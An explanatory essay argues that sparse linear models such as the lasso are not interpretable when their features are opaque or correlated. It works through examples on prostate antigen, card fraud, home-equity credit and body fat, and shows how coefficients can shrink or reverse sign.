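# Why a sparse model over opaque or correlated features is not interpretable

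## What do people mean when they call a sparse model interpretable?

A sparse model is a predictive formula that uses only a few of its available inputs. The usual example is a regression in which most inputs have a coefficient of exactly zero, so the model fits on one line and a person can work out any prediction by hand. Doctors, lenders and courts use such formulas, and people in statistics and machine learning routinely call them interpretable, in contrast to neural networks with millions of parameters. But the word has no agreed technical meaning. Someone who calls a formula interpretable may mean only that the arithmetic is easy to follow, or that people can learn something about the disease or the borrower from the coefficients.

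### Linear and logistic regression

A linear regression predicts a number by multiplying each input by a weight and adding up the results:

$$\hat y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_p x_p$$

The inputs $x_1, \dots, x_p$ are the features, or predictors. The weights $\beta_1, \dots, \beta_p$ are the coefficients, and the intercept $\beta_0$ is the prediction when every feature equals zero. The standard way to fit the formula is ordinary least squares, which chooses the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared prediction errors. Features can be raw measurements, such as age, or functions of them, such as the logarithm of age or age multiplied by blood pressure. The model is still linear in whichever features the analyst enters. Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026) write in *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* that "linear" always means linear relative to a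 fixed set of features, so changing the set changes what counts as linear.

Logistic regression handles yes-or-no outcomes by converting the same weighted sum $s$ into a probability, $1/(1+e^{-s})$. Each coefficient affects the odds, which roughly double when the sum rises by 0.7. Lipton (2016) notes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that the credit-scoring company FICO builds its models this way and cites interpretability as a reason.

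The size of a coefficient depends on its feature's units. A weight measured in grams gets a coefficient a thousand times smaller than the same weight measured in kilograms. Analysts therefore often standardise features, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, so that each coefficient gives the change in the prediction per standard deviation of its feature. The average product of two standardised features is their correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and equals zero when there is no linear relation between them. Collinearity is strong correlation among the features of a regression.

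Textbooks usually explain a coefficient as the change that goes with one more unit of its feature, "holding the other features fixed". In the formula, if two cases differ by one unit in feature $j$ and agree on everything else, all the other terms cancel and the two predictions differ by exactly $\beta_j$.

### The lasso, with an example by hand

Ordinary least squares almost never produces a coefficient of exactly zero. The most widely known method that does is the lasso ("least absolute shrinkage and selection operator"), which Tibshirani (1996) proposed in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*. It minimises the same squared error, but under a budget $t$ for the total size of the coefficients:

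$$\min_{\beta}\ \sum_i \Big(y_i - \beta_0 - \sum_j \beta_j x_{ij}\Big)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j |\beta_j| \le t$$

An equivalent version replaces the budget with a penalty, $\lambda \sum_j |\beta_j|$, added to the error. The features need to be standardised first, because otherwise measuring a feature in kilograms instead of grams would change how much of the budget it uses.

Why should this give zeros? Ryan Tibshirani and Wasserman, in their lecture notes *A Closer Look at Sparse Regression*, strip the problem down to one observed value $Y$ and one number $\mu$ to estimate. Minimising $\tfrac12 (Y-\mu)^2 + \lambda|\mu|$ moves $Y$ towards zero by $\lambda$, and stops at zero if $Y$ is smaller than $\lambda$ in absolute value. With $\lambda = 0.2$, a value of 0.69 becomes 0.49 and a value of 0.15 becomes 0. Ridge regression, an older method, penalises the square $\mu^2$ instead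 and divides every value by $1 + 2\lambda$, so 0.15 becomes about 0.11 and nothing ever reaches zero. When the features are uncorrelated, the lasso treats each least-squares coefficient in just this way. (Correlation complicates which features survive.)

The main worked example in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso* concerns men about to have their prostates removed because of cancer. The outcome is the logarithm of prostate-specific antigen, a protein in the blood, and there are eight clinical measures to predict it from. Tibshirani set the budget by generalised cross-validation, which estimates the error on new cases. Five of the eight coefficients came out as zero, leaving

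$$\text{predicted log antigen} = 2.48 + 0.56\,(\text{log cancer volume}) + 0.10\,(\text{log prostate weight}) + 0.16\,(\text{seminal vesicle invasion})$$

with all three features standardised. Seminal vesicle invasion records whether the cancer has spread into the glands next to the prostate. Now take a man whose log cancer volume lies one standard deviation above the average, whose log prostate weight lies one below, and whose invasion value lies two above. His prediction is 2.48 + 0.56 − 0.10 + 0.32 = 3.26, against 2.48 for a man who is average on all three. A second man with the same prostate weight and invasion value but an average cancer volume gets 2.70, which is lower by 0.56.

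The lasso limits the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. That sum is 1.86 for the eight least-squares coefficients and 0.82 for the three nonzero lasso coefficients, or 44 per cent as much, which is the fraction that cross-validation chose. Part of the reduction came from dropping features such as age, whose least-squares coefficient was −0.15, and part came from shrinking the coefficients that remained. For example, the coefficient of seminal vesicle invasion fell from 0.32 to 0.16.

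### The case for few terms

Tibshirani wanted an alternative to least squares that would be more accurate on new data and easier to interpret. With many predictors, he wrote, analysts would often like to find a smaller subset "that exhibits the strongest effects". Of the two standard alternatives, ridge regression is stable but keeps every feature, so in his view it doesn't give an easily interpretable model. Best subset selection, which looks for the best-fitting group of a given size, does give one, but a small change in the data can lead to a very different group. He proposed the lasso to get some of the benefits of both.

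On prediction the lasso has good theoretical backing, and the theory does not require the world to be linear. Wasserman (2014), in *Discussion*, a comment on a paper about significance tests for the lasso, sets out a guarantee that assumes little more than independent cases and bounded variables. Let $R(\beta)$ be the average squared error on a new case, $\hat\beta$ the lasso's coefficients, and $\beta_*$ the best coefficients with total size at most $L$. With $n$ cases, $p$ features and all variables at most $C$ in size, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

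$$R(\hat\beta) \le R(\beta_*) + \sqrt{\frac{8C^2L^4}{n}\log\frac{2p^2}{\delta}}$$

The number of features appears only inside a logarithm, so going from 100 candidates to 10,000 widens the margin by just about 31 per cent (at $\delta = 0.05$). The inequality bounds the prediction error, but it doesn't limit how far any single coefficient may lie from its counterpart in $\beta_*$.

Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) argue in *Interpretable machine learning* that when few enough parameters are nonzero, a practitioner can take the corresponding variables to be meaningfully related to the outcome and can interpret the size and direction of the parameters. The selected set of variables must also be stable. If small perturbations of the data change it, they write, nobody should interpret the coefficients. *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable*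 (2025) says that using a small subset of the features makes it easier for a human to track the model's reasoning, and gives the lasso as the canonical example.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues against deploying a black box and then fitting a simpler model to explain it. A black box is a model that is too complicated for anyone to follow or that its owner keeps secret. Rudin argues that the explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the black box everywhere could replace it. An interpretable model doesn't need a second model to explain it. She writes that sparsity is often a useful measure of interpretability for tabular data, because people can handle only about seven things at once, give or take two.

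Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions and that takes more than 130 factors. A list of three if-then rules using only age, sex and number of past offences had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. The short list also leaves less room for clerical mistakes. If each entry in a 130-item form has a 1 per cent chance of a typing error, and the errors are independent, about 73 per cent of forms will contain at least one. COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. If the score were transparent, they could see that it leaves this out.

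A scoring system is the linear counterpart of a rule list. It is a sparse linear model whose coefficients are small whole numbers, called "points". Physicians have created hundreds of them by hand. Rudin's group uses an algorithm to learn them from data by minimising the logistic-regression loss plus a penalty for each nonzero coefficient. One of the resulting models is a five-term score for the risk of rearrest.

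Rudin's argument requires more than a short formula. She says there is no general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability when data are structured and have "naturally meaningful features". In her project on failures of the New York City electrical grid, the most accurate predictors were sparse models whose meaningful features the team had developed by repeatedly examining results and reprocessing the data. She also holds that interpretability has no all-purpose definition and that sparsity is useful in some domains but not others.

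### Lipton's three kinds of transparency

Lipton argues that if interpretability has no single definition, anyone who calls a model interpretable should say which definition they are using. He uses "transparency" to mean some understanding of how a model works, and he distinguishes three kinds, depending on whether a person understands the whole model, its parts, or the procedure that trained it.

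**Simulatability** concerns the whole model. A person should be able to take the input data and the parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation needed to produce a prediction. The prostate formula easily meets this standard. Lipton says this notion fits the common claim that lasso models are more interpretable than dense linear models on the same inputs. People can disagree about how much time is reasonable. Lipton thinks the limits of human cognition put some bound on that disagreement, though he allows that it might still span several orders of magnitude. A linear model with enough terms can be harder to work through than a compact neural network.

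**Decomposability** means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. A branch of a decision tree might correspond to "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150", and a coefficient might describe the strength of association between a feature and the outcome. Lipton notes that this requires the inputs themselves to be individually interpretable, which rules out some models with highly engineered or anonymous features.

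**Algorithmic transparency** concerns training. Lipton writes that for linear models, we understand the shape of the error surface and can prove that training will converge to a unique solution, even on unseen datasets. No such proofs existed for deep learning when he wrote.

Lipton then considers the popular belief that linear models are more interpretable than deep networks. He finds it uncontroversial for algorithmic transparency, but otherwise the answer depends on the inputs. A high-dimensional linear model is not simulatable, and one with heavily engineered features is not decomposable. These problems are independent, and sparsity directly addresses only the first. Lipton adds that linear models often need heavily hand-engineered features to match the accuracy of deep networks, which tend to work on raw or lightly processed data.

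A decade later, much of the literature still grants decomposability to linear models as a class. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi et al., 2026) benchmarks sixteen interpretable methods on 216 real-world datasets and sorts the methods using Lipton's three kinds. Billa and colleagues label linear regression, logistic regression and the lasso "decomposable" because these models assign scalar weights to features, "where the magnitude and sign directly indicate contribution". The label applies to the method, so it stays the same whatever a dataset's columns contain. Even a lasso over polynomial terms (squares, cubes and products of the original columns) gets it, although Billa and colleagues remark elsewhere that the added terms sacrifice transparency.

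Lipton requires each input to have an intuitive meaning. The benchmark's requirement is slightly different, that someone can analyse each component independently, though the benchmark is about predictive performance and does not try to measure interpretability. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) similarly calls a linear model "directly interpretable" because each feature has a weight that quantifies its contribution.

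### Three readings of a coefficient

Contribution to what? A reader can take the 0.56 on log cancer volume in at least three ways, and they need different evidence.

On a **reading of the model**, 0.56 describes the formula. If that input rises by one standard deviation and the other two stay fixed, the output rises by 0.56. Anyone can check this by arithmetic, and it would also hold for a formula fitted to random numbers. Many textbooks describe a coefficient as the change in the outcome when the feature changes. Wasserman calls this incorrect, because the coefficient is the change in our prediction of the outcome.

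On a **reading of the data**, the coefficient describes a population. Among men like those in the study, and comparing men alike in prostate weight and seminal vesicle invasion, those with larger tumours tended to have more antigen. A coefficient can summarise a relationship even if it isn't a straight line. *Reorganizing Graduate Statistical Inference for Modern Biostatistical Practice* (2026) recommends teaching coefficients as population summaries of this kind and not as parameters of a true linear model. *Valid post-selection inference* (Berk, Brown and colleagues, 2013) explains that the least-squares coefficient is the slope of the outcome on the residual left after predicting cancer volume from the other features in the model. Its value therefore depends on which other features are included. It also depends on the population, since a different mix of patients can have a different best-fitting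 line. A lasso coefficient needs a further adjustment because the penalty has shrunk it. The lasso gives 0.56 for cancer volume, while least squares on the same three prostate features gives 0.65.

On a **causal reading**, the coefficient predicts the result of an intervention. If a treatment shrank the tumour by one standard deviation on the log scale, log antigen would fall by 0.56. Wasserman distinguishes the average outcome when we observe a feature at some value from the average outcome when we set it to that value. The two agree if the feature was randomly assigned, as in a randomised trial. Otherwise they can differ because of confounders, variables that influence both the feature and the outcome. The causal reading fails when a model predicts a cause from its own effect, a case described in *Comment on "Statistical Modeling"* (2021). For example, a doctor may infer an infection from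 a fever. The coefficient on fever may be large and very useful for prediction, but bringing the fever down does not remove the infection. *Regression and Causality* (2020) concludes that coefficients can explain an outcome only within an explicit causal framework whose assumptions are stated and assessed.

Advocates of sparse models do not all mean the same thing by "interpretable". For Rudin, an interpretable model supplies an explanation faithful to what it computes, and she distinguishes understanding how a model works from understanding how the world works. Murdoch and colleagues also want to learn about the data from the model, which is why they include a condition about stability. They treat causal inference as a separate subject, to which an interpretable model can at most supply hypotheses. People who use the formulas may be less careful. Wasserman observes that most users of regression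 methods are not statisticians and are likely to read the coefficients causally "no matter how many warnings we give".

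## Can a model be easy to calculate and still be impossible to understand?

If we remove the variable names from the prostate formula in the lasso example, we get 2.48 + 0.56*a* + 0.10*b* + 0.16*c*. The formula is still simulatable, because a reader given the values 1, −1 and 2 can work out the prediction, 3.26, and can see that *a* has more weight than *b*. But the reader can no longer judge whether a positive coefficient on *a* makes medical sense, and wouldn't notice if someone had swapped two of the columns. The formula is just as short as before, but it is no longer decomposable, because decomposability requires every input to have its own meaning.

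People rarely delete feature names, but features become opaque in other ways. The mildest is hand engineering, where an analyst uses well-understood measurements to compute a feature that predicts better, such as a ratio or the slope of a line through twelve hours of heart rates. Anyone with the formula can recompute the feature, but they may still struggle to say what a high value means. Another way is anonymisation, where the data's owner renames or recodes a column, usually for privacy or commercial reasons. The column may be something as plain as age, but outsiders can't tell.

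A latent component is an unmeasured variable that an algorithm computes from many columns. The usual algorithm is principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces correlated columns with uncorrelated weighted sums of them and ranks the sums by how much they vary. The weights, called loadings, are not chosen to be meaningful. A neuron's activation is also a latent feature, but it takes a much longer calculation. Finally, a feature can be the output of another model, such as a credit score. Most people know roughly what a credit score is for, but the calculation happens outside the model that uses it and may be secret.

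### The number of terms depends on the columns

Suppose a dataset has two standardised features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, with a positive correlation. PCA replaces them with

$$z_1 = \frac{x_1 + x_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad z_2 = \frac{x_1 - x_2}{\sqrt 2}$$

This loses no information, since anyone can add or subtract the two components to get the original features back. Now consider the score $z_1 - z_2$. It has two terms and uses every available column. But substituting the definitions gives

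$$z_1 - z_2 = \frac{(x_1 + x_2) - (x_1 - x_2)}{\sqrt 2} = \sqrt 2\, x_2$$

which has one term and ignores $x_1$ altogether. For a case with $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 1$, the components are about 2.83 and 1.41, and both formulas give 1.41. They agree on every other case too, so no data could tell them apart. Is this a sparse model? In the original columns it is, and in the components it isn't. The score $z_1$ has the opposite problem, because it has a single term but depends on both measurements.

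The lasso's predictions can depend on whether it gets the original columns or the components. The scores $z_1 - z_2$ and $\sqrt 2\,x_2$ are equal, but the absolute coefficients add up to 2 in the first and about 1.41 in the second. If the lasso limits that sum to 1.5, it can produce this score from the original columns but not from the components. Ridge regression adds up squared coefficients, which gives 2 either way, so its predictions are the same for both pairs of columns (provided nobody rescales the components). So the lasso favors scores that need few terms in the columns the analyst supplied. That can be sensible if the columns are things that people measure and have names for.

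The effect grows with the number of columns. Let $c = a_1x_1 + \dots + a_{30}x_{30}$ be one component over thirty inputs, with loadings whose squares add up to 1. The formula $0.5c$ has one term, but if the loadings are all equal, each is about 0.18, and the formula expands to a sum of all thirty inputs, each with a coefficient of about 0.09. Using it requires thirty measurements, and a mistake in any of them changes the prediction. Rudin's practical arguments for short models, that they reduce typing errors and make omissions visible, therefore do not apply to $0.5c$.

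"Holding the other features fixed" also means something different for principal components. If $z_1$ rises by one unit while $z_2$ stays fixed, $x_1$ and $x_2$ both rise by about 0.71. The coefficient on $z_1$ describes that joint change, which may never occur in a real patient or borrower. Even the coefficient's sign can't be interpreted without the loadings, because PCA leaves the sign of each component arbitrary. One program may report a component and another its negative, which flips the sign of the coefficient.

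### Card fraud and home loans

The best-known public dataset on credit-card fraud, *creditcard* (Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi, 2015), covers 284,807 transactions that European cardholders made over two days in September 2013, of which 492 were fraudulent. The time and amount columns have their ordinary meaning, but the other 28, V1 to V28, are principal components. For confidentiality, the team released neither the original features nor much background about them.

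Very short models do well on these data. The dataset's page lists an area under the curve of 0.84 for a decision stump, which is a rule with one threshold on one column. This means the stump ranks a random fraud above a random genuine transaction about 84 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. Because 28 of the 30 columns are unnamed, probably nobody outside the project could say what the stump's column measures.

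Consider a logistic regression with three terms, using invented coefficients:

$$s = -4 - 0.8\,V_{14} + 0.5\,V_4 - 0.3\,V_{10}$$

For a transaction with $V_{14} = -5$, $V_4 = 3$ and $V_{10} = -2$, the sum is −4 + 4 + 1.5 + 0.6 = 2.1, which converts to a fraud probability of about 89 per cent. A reader can repeat this calculation for any transaction, see that V14 contributed most, and test the formula's accuracy on new cases. But the reader can't tell a fraud investigator whether to look at the shop, the hour or the customer's past spending. The formula leaves out the transaction amount, but the reader can't conclude that the amount is irrelevant, because the components may carry information about spending.

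The chapter *Machine learning for credit card fraud detection* in the same team's Fraud Detection Handbook lists "obfuscated features" among the dataset's limitations. It also says that this widely used dataset is the only public one of real card transactions. The team chose to cover logistic regression and decision trees in the chapter for their simplicity and interpretability. Logistic regression is simple on any dataset, but it offers little interpretability on the obfuscated features V1 to V28.

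The second dataset comes from the Explainable Machine Learning Challenge, which FICO, Google and several universities set up to encourage models that are both accurate and explainable, according to OpenML's *FICO-HELOC-cleaned* (2023). *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* (2020) reports that the data cover 10,459 customers who asked for home equity credit lines of \$5,000 to \$150,000. The task is to predict from 23 features whether a customer fell 90 days behind on payments within two years. Most of the features have names lenders would recognise, such as the number of satisfactory accounts. But one, ExternalRiskEstimate, appears to be a risk score that somebody else computed. *Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions* (2020) describes it as "credit score–like" and reports removing it before fitting rules because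 it made the explanations more opaque.

Other teams kept the external estimate. In *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), including Rudin, present a model whose online display shows the full computation. An applicant with an external estimate of 33 gets 0.782 + 0.748 + 0.595 + 0.768 − 1.094 = 1.799 risk points for it, and one with an estimate of 81 or more gets −1.094. Anyone can check this arithmetic, but the display starts from the 23 columns, so it can't show why the applicant's estimate was 33. Chen and colleagues themselves complain that the calculation of credit scores is proprietary and that applicants get confusing advice as a result, such as to keep their credit usage low and also to open more accounts.

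What would a three-term model tell a reader here? Again with invented numbers, let the risk score be

$$s = 3 - 0.05\,E + 0.02\,U - 0.03\,N$$

where $E$ is the external estimate, $U$ is the percentage of available revolving credit in use, and $N$ is the number of satisfactory accounts. This is much better than the fraud formula. The reader learns that the lender relies on an outside score, how much weight it gets, and that the lender also looks at credit use. However, the 0.02 on $U$ may not be all that credit use does. Amounts owed make up 30 per cent of an ordinary FICO score, Chen and colleagues note, and if $E$ is similar then it already includes $U$. Suppose $E$ falls by half a point for each extra percentage point of use. Then the risk score rises by 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.045, more than twice what the formula seems to show. An applicant who wants to know what paying down a card would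 do needs the second number, and only the owner of the external score can supply it.

*Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (2019) looks for a change in the inputs that would have turned a bad prediction into a good one. For one applicant, it found that ExternalRiskEstimate should have been 72 instead of −9. This is useful to the applicant because −9 is the code for "no bureau record", so the only problem is a missing record. An applicant whose estimate was 60 and should have been 72 would learn much less. *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data* (2019), which also searches for such changes, marks most of the credit features as free to vary, but not ExternalRiskEstimate.

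FICO's contest did not really test whether people understood a model's features. *AI Explainability 360* (2021) describes the entry that scored highest in FICO's empirical evaluation, a set of two rules with three conditions each. It was 72 per cent accurate, against about 74 per cent for the best model of any kind. The evaluators gave data scientists the explanations without the predictions and asked them to work out what the model would predict. This tests simulatability, and a person could pass it with a rule about an opaque feature such as V14 without knowing what the feature means.

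### Engineered features as the price of accuracy

Sometimes a linear model predicts well only with opaque features. In *Modeling Missing Data in Clinical Time Series with RNNs*, Lipton, Kale and Wetzel (2016) used the records of 10,401 stays in a children's intensive care unit to predict which of 128 diagnoses each patient had. The raw data were 13 measurements, such as heart rate and blood glucose, taken at irregular times. They compared logistic regression with a recurrent neural network, a model that processes a sequence hour by hour and carries information forward from earlier hours.

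| Model | Inputs | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | hourly values and markers for missing ones | 0.824 |
| Logistic regression | 1,040 engineered features | 0.847 |
| Recurrent network | hourly values and markers for missing ones | 0.873 |

The engineered features closed a little under half of the gap. Lipton later cited this work as a case where linear models can approach recurrent networks only by giving up decomposability, though "approach" seems to overstate how close logistic regression came. A simpler kind of neural network came much closer with the same engineered features, reaching 0.867.

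The team calculated the 1,040 features by taking 12 summaries of each of 13 measurements, such as its maximum and slope, and 8 summaries of when staff recorded it, over each of four time windows. One of the 8 timing summaries is the standard deviation of a marker that equals 1 in every hour without a reading. If a fraction $m$ of the hours lack a reading, this standard deviation is $\sqrt{m(1-m)}$. It peaks when half the hours lack a reading, and it equals 0.3 whether staff measured a patient in 10 per cent of the hours or 90 per cent. A positive coefficient on this feature therefore means that moderately frequent measurement raises the predicted risk, while very rare or very frequent measurement lowers it. Each step of the calculation is simple, but few doctors would work out this pattern from the coefficient.

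The logistic regression in this study used a squared penalty, as ridge regression does, so it was not sparse. A lasso might have cut the 1,040 features to ten. A doctor would find ten coefficients easier to interpret than 1,040, but no individual coefficient would be any clearer. Lipton and colleagues ask whether a linear model loses its main advantage when it gives up intelligible features for accuracy. Their network is complex, but its inputs, heart rates and glucose levels, are easy to understand.

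### What a reader needs from a feature

Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022), in *The Need for Interpretable Features*, argue that models are "only as interpretable as their features". They reviewed 106 papers that mention interpretable features and found that only 30 offered even a brief definition or measure. Usually the term just meant that people had made the features or could tell what they referred to. From projects in five fields the team concluded that this is too little, and it proposed a list of separate properties. These are the ones that matter most to someone who has to act on a prediction:

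| Property | What it requires | A feature that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | words or codes that the user knows | "x12", or an unexplained principal component |
| Human-worded | the most natural phrasing for the user | "gender is male: TRUE" |
| Understandable | a real-world quantity the user can reason about | the logarithm of humidity |
| Meaningful | a reason to believe it is related to the outcome | both parents' dates of birth are missing |
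| Trackable | a link back to the raw data | a filled-in value with no flag |
| Simulatable | enough detail to recompute it from the raw data | "test grade over time" |

Different people need features with different properties. A developer may be content with a feature labeled x12 if it predicts well, while surgeons in one of the projects wanted to see the original pulse signal behind an average. The properties can also conflict. Zytek and colleagues recommend combining many columns into a concept that users already have, such as "participation" for students in an online course. But they warn that a developer could use the same technique to hide information, such as race, by putting it in a broad feature called "socioeconomic factors". A short formula containing that readable feature would still hide the use of race.

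In some US counties, child-welfare staff who decide whether to investigate a report of abuse see a risk score from 1 to 20, which a lasso computes from more than 400 features. People had chosen the features by hand and worded them in ordinary language. Even so, most of the staff's confusion and distrust came from the features rather than the model or the type of explanation. Some of it came from awkward wording that could be rewritten, such as "role of child is sibling is FALSE". But one expert saw that missing dates of birth for both parents lowered the predicted risk, "which I can't imagine is protective". The meaning of that feature is clear, but the expert could not see why it should lower the risk.

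### Does the fault lie with the features?

Defenders of sparse models have a good answer to most of this, which is that Rudin's claim was always about data with naturally meaningful features. *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning (2023)*, which follows her, holds that understanding how a model decides implies understanding the role of each feature and each parameter. On this view, a formula in V4, V10 and V14 was never interpretable, so it isn't a counterexample. The same columns would be just as obscure in a neural network, which would also apply a complicated function to them.

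Sparsity also makes bad features easier to deal with. In the three-term credit formula, anyone can see that an outside score enters once and with what weight, whereas in a large network it could interact with everything else. Three columns are also easier to document than 400. Sometimes an analyst can drop the bad column altogether. *Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions* removed ExternalRiskEstimate and still got good accuracy from a simple set of rules.

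I think this answer is right about where the fault lies, but it has a cost for its defenders.

If the features determine whether a model is interpretable, then interpretability is a property of a particular formula with particular features and a particular reader. It can't be assigned to the lasso as a method, the way Billa and colleagues' benchmark assigns "decomposable". Understandable features may also be hard to find. Rudin's team found them for the New York electrical grid, but the intensive-care study needed obscure ones to get even halfway to the neural network's performance. Zytek and colleagues add that a model restricted to features that already seem meaningful can't discover patterns that nobody expected.

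Räz (2024), a philosopher of science, offers a different defence of sparse models in *ML interpretability*, one that does not require meaningful features. He separates understanding *of* a model from understanding the world *with* it, and concentrates on what he calls functional interpretability, which is how well a person grasps the function that takes the inputs to the prediction. Linear models do well because of their form. Each weight shows how strongly its input counts, the contributions add up, and a given change in an input has the same effect everywhere. Räz finds that functional interpretability declines with the number of inputs, the size of the model, the curves it allows for single inputs, and the interactions between inputs. He does not include the meaning of the inputs among these factors. He accepts the substance of Lipton's objection about engineered features, but sets it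 aside as a matter of understanding with the model. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) likewise treats interpretability as primarily a feature of a model's form, though it also gives a role to assigning meaning to components.

The missing dates of birth are a good example of Räz's distinction. The child-welfare expert knew what the feature was and whether it raised or lowered the score, so the expert was puzzled about the families and records.

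It fits the fraud formula less well, because whether that formula is interpretable depends on what we count as its inputs. The formula is about as easy to grasp as a function can be if the inputs are V4, V10 and V14, but as a function of a card transaction it also includes the PCA step, and outsiders don't know how many inputs that step has or what their loadings are. By Räz's criteria of input number and model size, they therefore can't tell how interpretable the whole function is. The same goes for a credit formula that contains a secret score. Räz cares about functional interpretability partly because people need to know what a model predicts before they can challenge it. A borrower who wants to do that starts from a credit history, so they also need to understand how ExternalRiskEstimate is calculated from that history.

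## Why does a coefficient change size or sign when a correlated feature is added?

Even easily understood features can have puzzling coefficients when they are correlated, as body weight and abdomen circumference are. *Sign Hacking with Auxiliary Variable Exploration in the Age of Big Data* (Hu and Yang, 2026) gives the correlations for a body fat dataset. Weight has a correlation of 0.62 with body fat percentage, so its coefficient in a regression on weight alone is also 0.62 (with both variables standardised). When abdomen circumference is added to the model, the coefficient on weight becomes −0.38, even though the data are the same and neither regression contains a mistake.

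### The two-feature formula

Suppose the outcome $y$ and two features $x_1$ and $x_2$ are all standardised. Let $r_{y1}$ and $r_{y2}$ be the features' correlations with the outcome, and $r_{12}$ their correlation with each other. Least squares chooses weights $b_1$ and $b_2$ that leave the prediction errors uncorrelated with both features, because otherwise a change in one of the weights could still reduce the errors. That gives two equations:

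$$r_{y1} = b_1 + r_{12}\,b_2, \qquad r_{y2} = r_{12}\,b_1 + b_2$$

The first equation splits the correlation of $x_1$ with the outcome into its own coefficient and a part that it borrows from $x_2$. Multiplying the second equation by $r_{12}$ and subtracting it from the first gives

$$b_1 = \frac{r_{y1} - r_{12}\,r_{y2}}{1 - r_{12}^2}$$

and swapping the labels 1 and 2 gives $b_2$. If the features are uncorrelated, each coefficient equals the feature's correlation with the outcome.

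Now let $r_{y1} = 0.4$, $r_{y2} = 0.6$ and $r_{12} = 0.8$. Then $b_1 = (0.4 - 0.48)/0.36 = -0.22$ and $b_2 = (0.6 - 0.32)/0.36 = 0.78$. Cases with a high $x_1$ tend to have high outcomes, but only because they usually have a high $x_2$ as well. Among cases with the same $x_2$, those with a higher $x_1$ tend to have lower outcomes.

The denominator is always positive, so the sign depends on the numerator. If $r_{y1}$ is positive, $b_1$ is negative whenever $r_{12}\,r_{y2} > r_{y1}$. If $r_{y1}$ is negative, $b_1$ is positive whenever $r_{12}\,r_{y2} < r_{y1}$. No correlation exceeds 1 in size, so the sign can change only if $r_{12}$ and $r_{y2}$ are both larger in size than $r_{y1}$. Therefore, only the coefficient of the feature more weakly correlated with the outcome can change sign. *Reversals of Least-Squares Estimates and Model-Independent Estimation for Directions of Unique Effects*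 (2015) gives conditions for reversals in models with more features.

In the body-fat data, weight has a correlation of 0.62 with fat, so its coefficient is positive when it is the only feature. Abdomen circumference has a correlation of 0.82 with fat and 0.87 with weight. The product of these two correlations is 0.71, which is more than 0.62, so the coefficient on weight becomes negative when abdomen circumference is added. The coefficient is negative because, of two people with the same abdomen circumference, the heavier one is probably taller or more muscular, and so has a lower percentage of fat.

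Often a coefficient just shrinks when a correlated feature is added. *Multiple Regression Is Not Multiple Regressions* (Morrissey and Ruxton, 2018) discusses a survey of Australian forest patches in which the more recently isolated patches had more birds. But the patches that had been isolated longest were also the most heavily grazed. Once grazing and the other measurements were in the model, the coefficient on year of isolation was much smaller and no longer statistically significant.

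An analyst can also cause a sign change on purpose. Hu and Yang prove that a large enough pool of candidate variables will, with high probability, contain one that reverses a chosen coefficient when added, leaves the other signs unchanged and makes the result look statistically strong. A reader who sees only the final short formula can't tell how many candidates the analyst tried. Hu and Yang suggest testing the formula on additional or independent data.

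### Reversal and noise are different problems

The −0.22 in the example follows from the correlations themselves. If those correlations hold in the whole population, the reversed sign is not due to an unstable estimate, and collecting more data will not make the coefficient positive. The coefficient has a different sign from the correlation because it measures the feature's relationship to the outcome among cases that share the same $x_2$, rather than across all cases.

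Estimates from a finite sample also contain noise, and collinearity increases it. The usual measure is the variance inflation factor (VIF). To get it for feature $j$, we predict that feature from all the others and call the share of its variance that they explain $R_j^2$. Then

$$\text{VIF}_j = \frac{1}{1 - R_j^2}, \qquad \text{variance of } \hat b_j \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{n} \times \text{VIF}_j$$

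where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the prediction errors, $n$ is the number of cases and the features are standardised. With two features, $R_j^2$ is simply $r_{12}^2$. The next table compares the example with an invented case in which both features have a correlation of 0.6 with the outcome and 0.95 with each other. The last two columns give the approximate chance that a sample yields a negative $b_1$.

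| $r_{y1}$, $r_{y2}$, $r_{12}$ | $b_1$ in the population | VIF | Negative with 50 cases | Negative with 5,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | −0.22 | 2.8 | 88% | nearly 100% |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.95 | 0.31 | 10.3 | 20% | nearly 0% |

A negative sign in the second row is due to chance, and a larger sample removes it. In the first row, a larger sample makes the negative sign more certain. Analysts commonly worry when a VIF exceeds 5 or 10, so the standard check would flag the second row but miss the reversal in the first. A reversal can happen at an even lower VIF. With correlations of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, $b_1$ is −0.09 and the VIF is only 1.1.

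A coefficient can be estimated precisely even when its variance inflation factor (VIF) is high. O'Brien (2007), in *A Caution Regarding Rules of Thumb for Variance Inflation Factors*, compares two hypothetical regressions. The first has 100 cases and a VIF of 1.25, and its features explain 40 per cent of the variance in the outcome. The second has 397 cases and a VIF of 20, and its features explain 90 per cent. The coefficient is 3.0 times its standard error in the first regression and 3.67 times in the second, so the estimate with the higher VIF is more precise.

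Kalnins and Praitis Hill (2023), in *The VIF Score. What is it Good For?*, warn against treating a low VIF as evidence that the coefficients are reliable. Omitting a relevant variable that is correlated with the included ones can badly bias their coefficients, and it also lowers the VIF.

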